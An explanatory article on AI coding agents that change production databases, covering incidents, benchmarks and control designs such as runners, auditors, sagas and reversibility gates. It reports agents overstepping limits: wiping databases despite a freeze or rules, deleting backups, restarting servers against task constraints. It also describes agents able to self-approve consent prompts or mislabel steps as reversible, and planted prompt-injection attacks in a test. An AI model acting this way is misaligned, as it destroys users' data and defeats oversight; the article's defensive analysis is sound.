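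On 28 July 2026, an AI agent gave Prisma the address of a production database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The fullest account, in Russian, is Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and repair the schema. Within ten minutes, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with production as the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding the schema from an outdated folder of migrations.

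The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 configurations for comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. The `BlogPost` and `ApiKey` tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations had never created them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and reported it to the developer. Backups and other sources supplied most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site and put the content back.

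Of the four cases, this one poses the biggest problem for the idea that requiring a plan first makes agents safe. `migrate diff` is a planning command that compares two schemas and prints the difference, so a team that required a reviewed plan before any change could easily have let the agent run it unreviewed. A linter would not have helped, because the wipe happened before there was a new migration to check. Since August 2025, Prisma (2025) had asked for explicit confirmation when an agent tried to reset a database, but this wipe came through a different command.

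The command would have failed if the agent's login could read the production tables but not change them. It would also have failed if the agent had been given a separate database for experiments and had no access to production's address.

People make the same mistake without an agent. In May 2026, a Railway customer reported that the application's tables had vanished after someone ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow database (*Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, 2026). A second customer lost every table the same way on 22 May (yura250292, *Production Data Loss*, 2026). A third found 37 tables with the right structure but apparently no data (yousefnijim, *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*). None of the three posts mentions an agent.

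Madden argues from such cases that the tools are at fault and that agents merely run into the same problems as people, only faster. He works for Prisma and is promoting its new version, but the three posts support what he says about the shadow database. His argument fits PocketOS less well. Railway's lack of a confirmation step made the deletion easier, but no error message had suggested deleting a volume.

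### Which control would have stopped each case?

| Case | Staged steps | Linter | Restricted credentials | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Only if enforced | Only if the command had to pass through it | Yes | Would shorten the repair |
| 87 tables | Yes, if enforced | Probably not | Yes | Would shorten the repair |
| PocketOS | No | No | Yes | Railway's own backups restored nearly everything |
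| Shadow database | No | No | Yes | Restored part of the data |

Restricted credentials would have worked in every case, but they can't replace the other controls, because an agent that runs migrations needs permission to change the schema. That permission is hard to divide in PostgreSQL, where the owner of a table can both alter and drop it, and there is no separate right to add a column. A team can use credentials to keep an agent out of other databases, but the agent can still run the wrong migration on the database it is meant to change.

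Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was moving a website using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent ran commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), the commands removed the production system and its backups.

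These stories are weak evidence of how often agents damage databases. They became known because the loss was total and somebody posted about it, and nobody has counted the migrations that agents run without trouble. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity describes losing a whole Supabase database after Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to reset an administrator's password. In *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, an agent turned to a database reset over an error that needed only a small code fix.

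Agents presumably also cause lock queues and slow down replicas, as people do, but a site that hangs for 90 seconds rarely makes the news. Finding such errors requires testing on databases that are in use.

### PGAIBench: changes to live clusters

In November 2026, Samokhvalov's company PostgresAI published version 0.2 of such a test, called PGAIBench. Each model works on a live PostgreSQL 18.7 cluster, with a primary and one standby (a replica that can take over), while other programs read and write data. PGAIBench measures what the model's change does to the running cluster, whereas a conventional coding test applies the change in a container and checks whether the unit tests pass.

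The company's examples of dangerous changes explain why valid SQL isn't enough:

| Change | In a small or idle test | On a live cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Raise `max_locks_per_transaction` on the primary first | Works on a single server | The standby stops applying changes until it restarts with a value at least as high |
| Enter a name in `synchronous_standby_names` that matches no standby | PostgreSQL accepts it | Commits wait for a confirmation that never comes |
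| Drop a table | Takes milliseconds with 128 rows | With 5.1 TiB, can hold up the standby |
| Call a function that creates a temporary table | Fast with no idle connections | Sessions compete for an internal lock when thousands of connections are idle |

Only some of these are migrations. Others change the server's configuration, and expand and contract has no direct equivalent there. A database administrator would still recognize the problem of deciding which servers have to change first.

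Acting alone, the models measurably harmed live clusters 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest overall score but failed one task in all five repeats. The task implicitly ruled out restarting the server, and the model violated that constraint each time. Three runs broke live primaries. The other two stopped during a rehearsal, but only because they exceeded a threshold the model had set for the period after the change.

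Five failures out of five suggest a consistent misreading of the task rather than bad luck. They also make the total of 13 harms harder to interpret. That total probably includes the three broken primaries, in which case nearly a quarter of the harms come from one model repeating one mistake.

xAI's Grok 4.7 made a different error. It dropped indexes that looked unused on the primary and crippled a read replica that relied on them. Dropping an index is a contract step, and checking that nothing still used these indexes meant looking at the usage figures on both servers.

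### Analyst, Auditor and Actor

PostgresAI proposes to divide an agent's work among three roles, a design it calls AAA:

| Role | What it is | What it does | Can it write to production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | An AI model | Investigates, drafts a change request and tries it out on a clone | No |
| Auditor | A separate AI model | Reads the request and the measurements from the clone, then approves, rejects or returns it | No |
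| Actor | An ordinary program with fixed rules | Rehearses every step on a live clone and applies the approved ones | Yes, and nothing else can |

The Analyst might ask to make `first_name` required in the `users` table. The Actor would run the command on a two-server clone and record locks, errors and the standby's progress. If queries failed or replication hung, the change would go no further, and no model would need to judge the result. Otherwise, the Auditor would read the measurements and decide whether to approve the change. After an approved change reaches production, both models receive the outcome.

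Under this design, the deletion at PocketOS couldn't have happened as it did, because the agent wouldn't have had a token that could delete the volume. The Actor, which holds the only production credentials, doesn't attempt unplanned fixes when it encounters an error. The design also removes routine human approval. PostgresAI aims for one experienced engineer to oversee 1,000 clusters, which would leave no time to read each migration.

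The rehearsal caught broken queries, stalled locks and replication failures. It missed Grok's dropped indexes because its checks covered only the primary. The Auditor has to catch errors of that kind, and in the tests Auditors failed in two ways. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, approved the dangerous `SET NOT NULL` mentioned earlier after a fast, clean run on a small table. The scan that blocks a large table for minutes takes almost no time on a small one, so the run did not show the danger. Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to noise in the measurements and blocked almost everything. For most models, though, evidence from the clone cleared up false alarms.

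PostgresAI then ran the changes the models had already made through the whole process. The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the other 378.

This is a good result, but the design will probably do less well in practice. PostgresAI describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample, meaning the design was tested on failures PostgresAI already had. A gate usually does better on known failures than on new ones. The replay also leaves out retries. In real use, a rejected Analyst would try again, and its second attempt might be better, or it might be a harmful change that the Auditor finds easier to accept.

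The sample is also small. Even if the 13 cases were independent, which they probably aren't, a gate that blocks 12 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 64 percent to nearly 100 percent. The 378 others were "safe or unclassified", so some may have done harm that nobody measured. PostgresAI also sells what the results favour. Its *Zero drama Postgres* offers to rehearse every change on a full copy of the customer's data.

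The two groups total 391 changes, of which 13, or about 3 percent, did measured harm. That rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary work, because the test's scenarios deliberately include traps. The approval figure matters because most of the changes did no measured harm. An Auditor that blocked one safe change in ten would have stopped about 38 useful changes to prevent 12 harmful ones, and engineers would soon have looked for a way around it.

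### DBA-Bench and a newer comparison

University researchers had reached a more pessimistic result in July 2026. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DBA-Bench*, gave agents 106 faults to repair in running PostgreSQL databases, restoring each database from a snapshot before every run. They tested six systems built directly on general AI models and two specialized database agents that used GPT-5.5. Each tried every scenario once, which makes 848 runs:

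| Result | Share of automated runs |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Fault repaired | 19.6% |
| Safe Pass | 12.4% |

The best automated system achieved a Safe Pass in 19 of the 106 scenarios (17.9 percent), while human database administrators did so in 99 (93.4 percent). Across all the automated systems, the Safe Pass rate fell from 19.6 percent on easy scenarios to 7.6 percent on hard ones.

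The last two rows of the table differ by about 60 runs. If a Safe Pass is a successful repair that also stayed within the safety limits, as the name suggests, then more than a third of the successful repairs broke a limit. An operator who checked only whether the fault was gone would have counted all of them as successes.

The results of DBA-Bench and PGAIBench are closer than they appear, because the two benchmarks count different outcomes. An agent that studies a fault, changes nothing and gives up fails DBA-Bench without doing any damage. PGAIBench's 13 harms are cases in which a model damaged a cluster. The tasks differ too, since repairing a fault of unknown cause is harder to plan in stages than splitting a column.

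The models in DBA-Bench are also no longer the newest. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a larger test with 454 expert-reviewed cases on PostgreSQL and MySQL. The best agent, using GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, while most scored below 45. The score combines the database's performance after the repair with another model's grade for the agent's report, which takes operational safety into account. It can't be compared directly with a Safe Pass rate, so it doesn't show that agents' performance has tripled since July. The cases were also selected to be difficult. Zhao and colleagues describe DBA-Bench as having 241 cases, some on TiDB, so that test has apparently grown too.

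### Do agents know the safe patterns?

Mashraki sums up Atlas' view of such failures: "Knowledge was never the gap. Enforcement is." He argues that an agent can build an index without blocking a table, but still ships the blocking version unless something forces it not to.

PostgresAI's experience supports the first half. When asked a single question about safe migrations, the leading models already include `lock_timeout`, `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY` and `NOT VALID` in their answers, so such questions no longer separate good models from bad ones. Mashraki's own evidence is an illustrative scenario in which an agent adding a unique constraint writes the blocking command, receives the linter's warning and produces the safe pair of commands without further help. That is plausible, since the safe form is in PostgreSQL's manual, but he doesn't report how often real agents do it.

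PocketOS's agent listed the rules it had broken after someone asked, when the damage was already visible. Its explanation shows that the model could connect its action with the rules afterwards, but not that the rules affected what it did during those nine seconds.

"Knowledge" can mean knowing how PostgreSQL works or knowing the state of a particular database. A model may know that PostgreSQL counts index use separately on each server but not know the counts on a particular replica. Grok's error looks like a gap in the second kind of knowledge, and a query on the replica would have supplied the missing fact. Mashraki's ENUM scenario is similar, because the project's code didn't include the size of the table or the disk. He describes this kind of gap elsewhere in the article when he writes that an agent composing its own migration is guessing at the state of production.

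Models can also lack general knowledge about less common systems. Yugabyte's *Good Code, Wrong Model* examines code written for YugabyteDB, which spreads data over several servers but accepts PostgreSQL's SQL. Models have learned from millions of examples written for a single server. Most of that code also works on YugabyteDB, so the exceptions are easy to overlook. Yugabyte reports a measurable gap between the code models write and the code its database needs. Forcing an agent to apply the patterns it has learned would not close that gap.

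*What to Put in Your AGENTS.md* (Sundarani, 2026) suggests a milder remedy than enforcement: putting the right database procedure in the file of instructions that agents read at the start of their work. Without such instructions, Sundarani writes, an agent falls back on habits from its training. Instructions probably do help with ordinary migrations, but they don't remove the need for enforcement. Lemkin's agent had a freeze to observe and PocketOS's had a rule against destructive actions, yet each deleted a database.

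Each of these diagnoses fits what its author's company sells. Atlas sells checks that block a migration, PostgresAI sells rehearsals, and Prisma sells a tool with workflows for agents. A fair test would give the same models the same migrations under three conditions: with no guidance, with the safe procedure in the instructions, and with a gate that rejects unsafe commands and lets the model try again. If instructions worked as well as the gate, Mashraki would be wrong about enforcement. PGAIBench comes closest to the third condition, but its replay didn't give the models a second attempt.

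Mashraki's claim holds up best for well-known PostgreSQL commands whose danger is visible in the SQL. A linter can reject a plain `SET NOT NULL` every time, regardless of what the agent knows. GLM-5.3 was part of the enforcement when it approved the same command, misled by a test on a table too small to show the lock.

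## What would a plan in reversible steps require of an agent?

The engineers who split `name` knew which versions of the program were running, whether the backfill had finished, and how long they could still roll back, but none of this appears in their SQL. An agent that plans such a change has to write this information into the plan, because a reviewer or an automatic gate can check only what the plan contains.

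Each step needs six entries. This is how step 5 of the name split might look, in which the program stops writing the old column:

```yaml
starting_state: every machine runs the new-read version; name accepts nulls
action: deploy build 418 of the program (the final version)
check_afterwards: a test sign-up fills both new columns and leaves name null
way_back: reinstall the new-read version, then run the reverse backfill
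way_back_closes: when anyone drops name
evidence_for_next_step: no query has read name for 100 days; a test restore worked
```

The starting state keeps the plan from running on the wrong database, or on the right one after someone has changed it. The action is an exact build or command, because "clean up the old column" is ambiguous. The check has to be able to fail if the step didn't work, so "the deployment finished without errors" is not enough, since it would pass even if the new version saved no names.

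Ordinary down migrations have no place to record when a step stops being reversible. Often this depends on an event rather than a date. Step 1, for example, stops being reversible when the first visitor uses the two name boxes.

The agent must leave irreversible steps as late as the task allows and get separate approval for each. If one approval in January covered all six steps, the approver would be agreeing to drop the column months before anyone could confirm from the query log that nothing reads it.

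Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give a general reason for this order. They sort an agent's actions into four classes: those that only read, those with an exact inverse, those that a later action can offset, and those that nothing can repair. If the user changes the request halfway through, abandoning a read carries no penalty, and an exact inverse takes one more action. Offsetting an action always carries some penalty, and an irreparable action that conflicts with the new request makes that request impossible to satisfy in full. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the paper's contribution here is mainly to state the problem clearly. The result is still useful because it shows that a better planner can't reduce the penalty for reversing an action the agent has already taken, but different tools or leaving irreparable actions until later can help.

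Zhai and colleagues also score a task by the share of its tools that fall in the first two classes. An agent with nine harmless tools and one that deletes storage volumes would get a safe-looking 0.9, no matter how often it used the tenth tool or how much it destroyed. The plan therefore has to describe each step separately.

### What Prisma 8 checks

Prisma 8 already implements three of the six entries: the starting state, the action and the check afterwards. Each migration records the schema version it starts from and the one it produces. The database stores a marker with its current version, and if the marker doesn't fit the project's migrations, Prisma stops before changing anything.

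Madden writes that this stops a migration sent to the wrong database, but it does so only if that database is at a different version. Staging and production databases that have run the same migrations have the same marker, so a migration meant for one would run on the other. A change made by hand doesn't alter the marker. According to Prisma, the migration then starts anyway, and later checks may stop it.

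Prisma's *How migrations work* describes those later checks. To add a `phone` column, Prisma:

1. checks whether the column already exists with the right type, and skips the operation if it does;
2. otherwise confirms that the table has no `phone` column;
3. runs the ALTER TABLE;
4. repeats the first check, and stops if it fails.

After the last operation, Prisma compares the whole database with the declared schema and only then updates the marker. Because it checks whether an operation's result already exists before running it, engineers can rerun an interrupted migration without repeating finished work.

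Each run on PostgreSQL is a single transaction, so it can't include `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, according to Prisma's *Editing a migration*. Prisma's own index operation blocks writes while it builds the index.

### What the four labels leave out

Every operation also has one of four labels. An additive operation creates something new. A widening one changes the structure without losing rows or values, a data operation changes rows but not structure, and a destructive one can lose rows or values. A gate could use these labels to decide which steps need approval, but they describe only part of the risk:

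| Operation on `users` | Label | Risk the label doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Add `first_name` | Additive | Undoing it later deletes what people have entered |
| Require a value in `first_name` | Widening | Sign-ups through old programs fail |
| Drop an index | Widening | Queries that relied on it slow down |
| Convert every `name` to capitals | Data | The original spelling is gone |
| Drop an empty column | Destructive | Programs that still read it fail |

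Prisma acknowledges the problem in the fourth row. If a migration has rewritten the values in a column, going back to the earlier schema does not bring back the old values, and the developer has to restore a copy of the database.

The labels also depend on definitions that can change. In sample output from an earlier article, Prisma marks "Set NOT NULL" as destructive. The current documentation lists it as widening, because the command fails if the column contains a null and doesn't delete anything. Either label is defensible, but a company that required approval for every destructive operation would have stopped reviewing this operation without changing its rule.

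Whoever writes SQL by hand also picks its label. An agent could therefore mark `DELETE FROM users` as additive, and `db migrate` would give no warning, because it warns only about operations marked destructive. The final comparison wouldn't detect the loss either, because an empty table still has the right columns. Prisma stores a code computed from the migration's contents and won't run a file that somebody has edited since, but this check can't detect a label that was wrong in the original file.

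The labels also don't put the steps in a safe order. Prisma's documentation includes a migration that replaces an `isAdmin` column with `role`. It adds the new column, fills it, makes it required and drops the old one, all in one run. During a rolling deployment, old copies of the program would fail as soon as the migration finished. The documentation also explains how to split the change into two migrations, but only to avoid maintaining an extra file. A gate could check the labels and reject any migration that both adds and destroys, much as Keystone's two branches do.

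### From a consent prompt to a list of operations

Earlier versions of Prisma rely on the user's consent. When Prisma detects that an agent has called `prisma migrate reset --force`, it blocks the command and returns instructions for the agent. According to the Prisma 7 reference, the agent has to explain what it is attempting, warn that the command irreversibly destroys all data, establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask the user for consent. Once the user agrees, the agent sets an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read, and runs the command again.

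The agent sets the variable itself, so Prisma can't distinguish an agent whose user agreed from one that never asked. Sundarani recommends telling agents not to approve the prompt for themselves, but then the safeguard again depends on the agent following an instruction.

Prisma 8 has no reset command. The nearest equivalent, `db update`, makes a database match the declared schema and stops if that would destroy data. It lists the destructive operations, and an agent or person can accept them with the option `-y`. Madden contrasts this with older options that accepted any data loss. This is an improvement if somebody reads the list. But if 87 tables are missing from the declared schema, the list contains 87 drops, and `-y` accepts them all.

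Prisma has no entries for the way back, when it closes, or what evidence the next step needs.

### Sagas: undoing a half-finished plan

Database researchers worked out a way to abandon a long plan partway through in the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, considered transactions that last for hours or days. Because such a transaction holds up everyone else, they proposed breaking it into smaller transactions *T₁* to *Tₙ*, each of which commits separately, and giving each one a compensating transaction, *C₁*, *C₂* and so on. The database then guarantees that it will run one of two sequences:

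> *T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tₙ*
>
> *T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C₂*, *C₁* for some 0 ≤ *j* < *n*

"Sagas" (1987) defines a saga as a sequence of transactions that the system can undo one by one if a later one fails. If a traveller needs three flights and the third is full, the system cancels the second booking and then the first.

A compensating transaction has to allow for what other people have done in the meantime. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and the saga adds one, making 41. Five other people then book, bringing the total to 46. To compensate, the system subtracts one, leaving 45, because restoring the original 40 would also erase the other five people's reservations.

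The final transaction needs no compensation, because the saga is complete when it commits. An irreversible action therefore fits naturally at the end of the plan. If a plan has two irreversible actions, every step after the first of them must eventually succeed if the system keeps retrying it. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this approach forward recovery, and suggest it for jobs such as paying interest on every account in a bank. An agent's plan could combine the two methods, compensating for failures before the first irreversible action and retrying after it.

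Compensation can also fail, for example because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping a second, differently written version of the compensation code, or having a programmer repair the first while the saga waits. Waiting does little harm because the saga holds no locks. They also require the system to save a step's compensation code before the step commits, since a crash could otherwise leave a finished step that nobody can undo. An agent should likewise record how to undo a step before taking it, and keep that record outside its own conversation, which may end or grow too long for the model to use reliably.

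### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to groups of AI agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000, with five bookings: a flight, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and the flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation. The system also records which bookings depend on which, so if the Cologne hotel is full, it can cancel only the affected bookings and replan that part of the trip. Airlines and hotels may charge for cancelling, so a traveller who cancels the whole trip can still lose money.

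Separate agents check the results, each with a narrow task and little text to read. Chang and Geng justify this partly with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what formal systems can prove and have little bearing on whether a model notices a mistake in a schedule. Their examples are more persuasive. In one, Claude 3.7 had to replan a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Its new plan left the oven unattended and cut an hour's drive to 30 minutes, although the task ruled out both.

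The experiments tested models available in March 2025, which are now several generations old, on four scheduling puzzles. Nobody made or cancelled a real booking, so the experiments can't show whether compensation works when an airline's system is slow or rejects a refund.

### Compensation or two structures side by side?

In expand and contract, operators can go back by reinstalling the old program, as long as the old column is still up to date. A saga has to compensate with a new action instead, because the earlier state is already gone.

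Keeping two structures requires extra storage, extra writes and months of waiting from the start, even if nothing goes wrong. Compensation requires almost nothing until something fails, but then the team depends on code that has probably never run in production, while the system is already in trouble. The old column, by contrast, is in use every day, so a fault in the dual writes has a good chance of showing up before anyone needs to go back. An agent should normally keep both structures when it can, and save compensation for actions where it can't.

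### Moving documents between storage buckets

The method works outside databases whenever the old and new versions can exist together. Suppose a company keeps 200,000 signed contracts in a bucket (a named container for files in a cloud service) and asks an agent to move them to a bucket in another region. The obvious command copies each file and deletes the original. If another program still uses the old addresses, that program fails, and the originals are no longer there to restore.

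In the plan below, each step starts from the state that the previous one produced:

| Step | Check afterwards | Way back | Closes at | Evidence before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the new bucket | It is empty and private | Delete it | Step 5 | The website can save and delete a test file there |
| 2. Send uploads and deletions to both buckets | A test file appears in both, then disappears from both | Use only the old bucket | Step 5 | No old copy of the program is running |
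| 3. Copy the existing files | File lists, checksums and access settings match | Delete the copies | Step 5 | A second comparison a day later also matches |
| 4. Read from the new bucket | Sample downloads succeed | Read from the old bucket | Step 5 | A week without missing-file errors |
| 5. Stop updating the old bucket | A test upload appears only in the new one | Repeat later uploads and deletions in the old bucket, then switch back | Step 7 | No program has read the old bucket for 100 days |
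| 6. Block access to the old bucket | A request for an old file fails | Restore access | Step 7 | Two weeks without complaints, and the contracts' owner approves |
| 7. Delete the originals | The old bucket is empty | None | | |

Step 2 includes deletions to prevent a problem like the one F1 had with its index. If a customer deletes a contract and the program removes it only from the old bucket, the contract reappears when the website starts reading from the new one. Even with step 2 in place, a customer might delete a file after the agent reads it but before the agent writes the copy.

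The check compares the two buckets' file lists in both directions, because the file counts can match even when the files differ. If one deleted contract has come back and one other file failed to copy, both buckets contain the same number of files.

Adding a copy can also do irreversible harm. If the new bucket is public and a stranger downloads a contract, deleting the copy from the bucket doesn't remove the stranger's copy. So the agent checks the access settings in step 1, while the bucket is still empty.

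Some storage services keep deleted files for a set period, such as 30 days. With such a service, step 7 could be undone during that period, as long as the agent can't shorten it or empty the store of deleted files.

The company pays for two copies of the files for about four months, which is probably worth it for signed contracts. The ordinary move command is fine for thumbnails that a program can regenerate in an hour.

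### Emails and payments

An email has no old version to keep beside the new one, and once it reaches someone's mailbox, the sender can only follow it with another message. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and a mistaken cheque with an order to stop payment, but they offer no remedy for a fired missile. Zhai and colleagues likewise say that a correction can offset a sent email, but that nothing can repair a settled payment.

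A correction is enough for an email that gives the wrong meeting time, but not for one that sends a customer list to a competitor. An agent therefore can't give its email tool a single label, reversible or irreversible, that covers every message.

Delaying an action leaves a limited time to cancel it. If outgoing messages wait for 15 minutes, anyone can cancel them, but the delay is useful only if a person or program checks the queue before they are sent. If a manager checks it once every morning, the delay needs to be at least a day.

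**Drafts** leave the last step to a person. This works for ten messages, but nobody will read 8,000 drafts carefully. For a mass mailing, it makes more sense to approve the text, send it to 20 people and wait a day before sending the rest.

Limits reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes, but they don't make those mistakes reversible. Suppose an agent wrongly pays 40 invoices of €500 each. A limit of €5,000 a day, combined with a daily check of the account, would reduce the company's loss from €20,000 to €5,000.

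If the bank's reply never arrives, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and retrying might pay the invoice twice. To guard against this, the agent can look for the result first, as in Prisma's order of checks. It gives each payment a unique reference and asks the bank whether a payment with that reference exists before trying again. Retrying is safer still if the bank rejects a second payment with the same reference.

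### Where should the rule be enforced?

A company can put the rule in the agent's instructions, in the permissions of its tools, or in a separate program that carries out the steps.

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to set up, and they can cover situations that no permission system anticipates. Sundarani's instructions include never dropping a table without confirmation and trying each migration on a temporary database first. But Sundarani also calls a rules file "prose, not enforcement" and recommends keeping production credentials away from agents.

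Tool permissions constrain an agent more firmly. An agent that can copy files but not delete them can't carry out step 7 of the document plan, whatever it concludes about its task. But permission to write files can be enough to destroy them, because an agent can often replace a document with an empty one of the same name.

Permission systems also check each request separately. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that this misses plans in which every action is allowed but the sequence does harm. For example, an agent may be allowed to copy and delete data, but it should not delete before the checksums match. Tallam proposes a system that tracks what the agent has done. Besides allowing or denying a request, it can pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, narrow the agent's rights, modify the request, defer it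 until a condition holds, or roll back an action. For step 7, it could defer the deletion until the access log had been clear for 100 days. Tallam has tested the core of the decision program but not the whole system with a live agent.

Mashraki also objects that controls on the agent have no access to the state of the database. A rule might stop an agent from opening a database client, but it can't detect that an ALTER it permits will hold a lock for 90 seconds. He recommends instead that a single program, the runner, have standing permission to change the schema, and that engineers, agents and applications have none. The runner executes only approved migrations, and immediately before each one it confirms, over the same connection, that the database is in the state the plan assumed. People can still make emergency changes by hand, but the company records them, and they show up as differences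 from the expected schema. The Actor in PostgresAI's design also works this way.

Mashraki's company sells such a runner, but his argument doesn't depend on the product. A single runner is the only one of the three arrangements in which an agent that ignores its instructions still can't skip a step. It has two gaps that a company would have to close itself:

- Under Mashraki's scheme, applications can still change data. An agent with the application's password can't drop the `users` table, but it can delete every row in it. Prisma 8 can reject a DELETE that has no condition, but only if the query goes through Prisma, and a condition such as `id > 0` would satisfy the rule.
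- A runner that carries out whatever the agent requests keeps the password safe but not the data. In July 2026 Madden announced a Prisma service that would run migrations remotely, try them on a duplicate of production on request, and take a backup before each real run. The agent would hold only a token for requesting migrations. If the token lets it order any migration it likes, it can still order the wrong one, so the runner has to check for approval too.

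### Who verifies the way back?

The agent that wrote the plan shouldn't decide whether its steps are reversible. PocketOS's agent guessed that deleting the volume would affect only staging. If it had filled in a plan, it might well have declared the step harmless in good faith. If steps marked reversible run immediately and others wait for a person, an agent trying to finish its task also has a reason to mark its steps reversible.

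The runner can assign the label itself, using a list that the people responsible for each system maintain. It treats any command missing from the list as irreversible. If the agent's label and the runner's differ, the stricter one applies, so an agent can increase the review a step gets but can't reduce it.

A label for a type of command isn't proof that a particular way back works, so the runner also has to try it. For a database step, it would:

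1. copy the production database and record its contents;
2. run the step on the copy;
3. add and change data through the new structure, including awkward values such as "Mary Ann" and "Smith";
4. run the way back, and measure how long it takes;
5. confirm that the old data is unchanged and that nothing written in between is missing.

Without the third step, dropping `first_name` would pass the test every time. The runner should also repeat the test shortly before each later step, since a rollback that worked earlier may no longer work.

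The runner should also gather the evidence for the next step itself. If the plan requires 100 days without a query on `name`, it should read the query log rather than accept the agent's unverified claim that the log is clear. A second model can look for errors in the plan, as in SagaLLM, but when the runner can measure something, the measurement is better evidence than either model's opinion.

Testing on a copy can't show whether a regulator requires the original files. Someone who knows how the company uses the data has to answer questions like this before approving the last step.

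## How well do undo and reversibility checks work for agents in tests?

A runner that treats reversible and irreversible steps differently needs correctly labeled steps and working undo procedures. Researchers tested both in 2026, mostly on simulated offices, shops and airlines. A few tests included a schema change, but none followed a migration from the first added column to the final drop.

### Labelling an action before it runs

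*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents Reversibility Classes, a list that assigns one of five levels to each of 536 tools. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Run a read-only query | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Save a version in Git | 31 |
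| R2 | A further action can offset it at a known cost | Create a table in SQLite, a small database | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or an open-ended effort | Remove files from Git's list of changes to save | 39 |
| R4 | Nothing can undo or offset it | Run an UPDATE in SQLite | 115 |

R1 requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can restore that state without help, and that nobody outside has seen the changed state. The UPDATE fails the first condition because the tool commits it immediately and keeps no copy of the old values.

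The level can also depend on how the agent uses a tool. For example, a file editor gets R0 when it only previews a change. A tool that isn't on the list normally counts as R4. By default, the gate requires approval for R2 and above and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permissions.

Waghmare and Sufi tested what the gate would have stopped by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, the test's designers had planted an attacker's instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47. The other 1,209 runs contained no attack, so every approval request in them would have interrupted ordinary work.

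| Rule | Attack actions it would have sent for approval | Approval requests in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the most severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about everything that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility gate, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The setups in the last two rows differ only in how they treat web pages. An agent can leak private data by putting it into the address of a page it opens, because whoever runs the site receives that address. Once the agent has read something, the gate therefore treats opening a page as irreversible unless the site is on an approved list. All 11 extra catches came from this rule, so they are good evidence for watching where data can leave but much weaker evidence that undo labels help.

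Nobody reran the agents with the gate in place, so it is also unknown how many of the 29 requests a person would have refused.

### Requiring an undo before the action

Before an agent changes anything, the program in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) must assemble a sequence of actions that would reverse the change. It uses a hand-written list of which tools reverse which, with a score between 0 and 1 for each pair. Changing the flights on a booking, for instance, scores below 1 because changing them back may cost money.

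A whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step *u*:

> φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over every step *u* in π

One irreversible step therefore brings the total to zero. This avoids the flaw in Zhai and colleagues' measure, where a dangerous tool could go unnoticed among many harmless ones. POLAR refuses a change if it finds no sequence or the score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each model made 150 attempts in each business, with and without POLAR. The average task score rose with POLAR in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On a scale from 0 to 1, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points at the airline, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. At the shop, those two lost more than 0.2 points each. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges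 there, which are common reasons for customers to contact a shop.

Even the gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo changes. In a separate airline test, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, which the airline doesn't have, so the program blocked nearly every change. The model they tested gained 0.087 points with this restriction and 0.080 with the full method. Stopping a weak agent from changing bookings seems to help by itself, since some tasks call for leaving the booking alone.

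POLAR also never ran any of the sequences it found. A reviewer can inspect the proposed steps for reversing an action before approving it, which is useful, but the test gives no evidence that those steps would work.

STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, can undo a repair after trying it. Kang and colleagues describe a design that divides the work into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken, and STRATUS keeps or reverses the repair based on a measure of the fault's severity. The undo agent can reset a wrong configuration setting, but a list of past actions wouldn't be enough to restore a deleted volume, because it doesn't contain the data.

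### An undo that deletes someone else's row

Waghmare and Sufi carried out the undo actions for a handful of tools. In one test, a tool created a table in SQLite, another writer added a row to it, and the undo action then dropped the table. The database matched its starting state exactly, but the other writer's row was lost.

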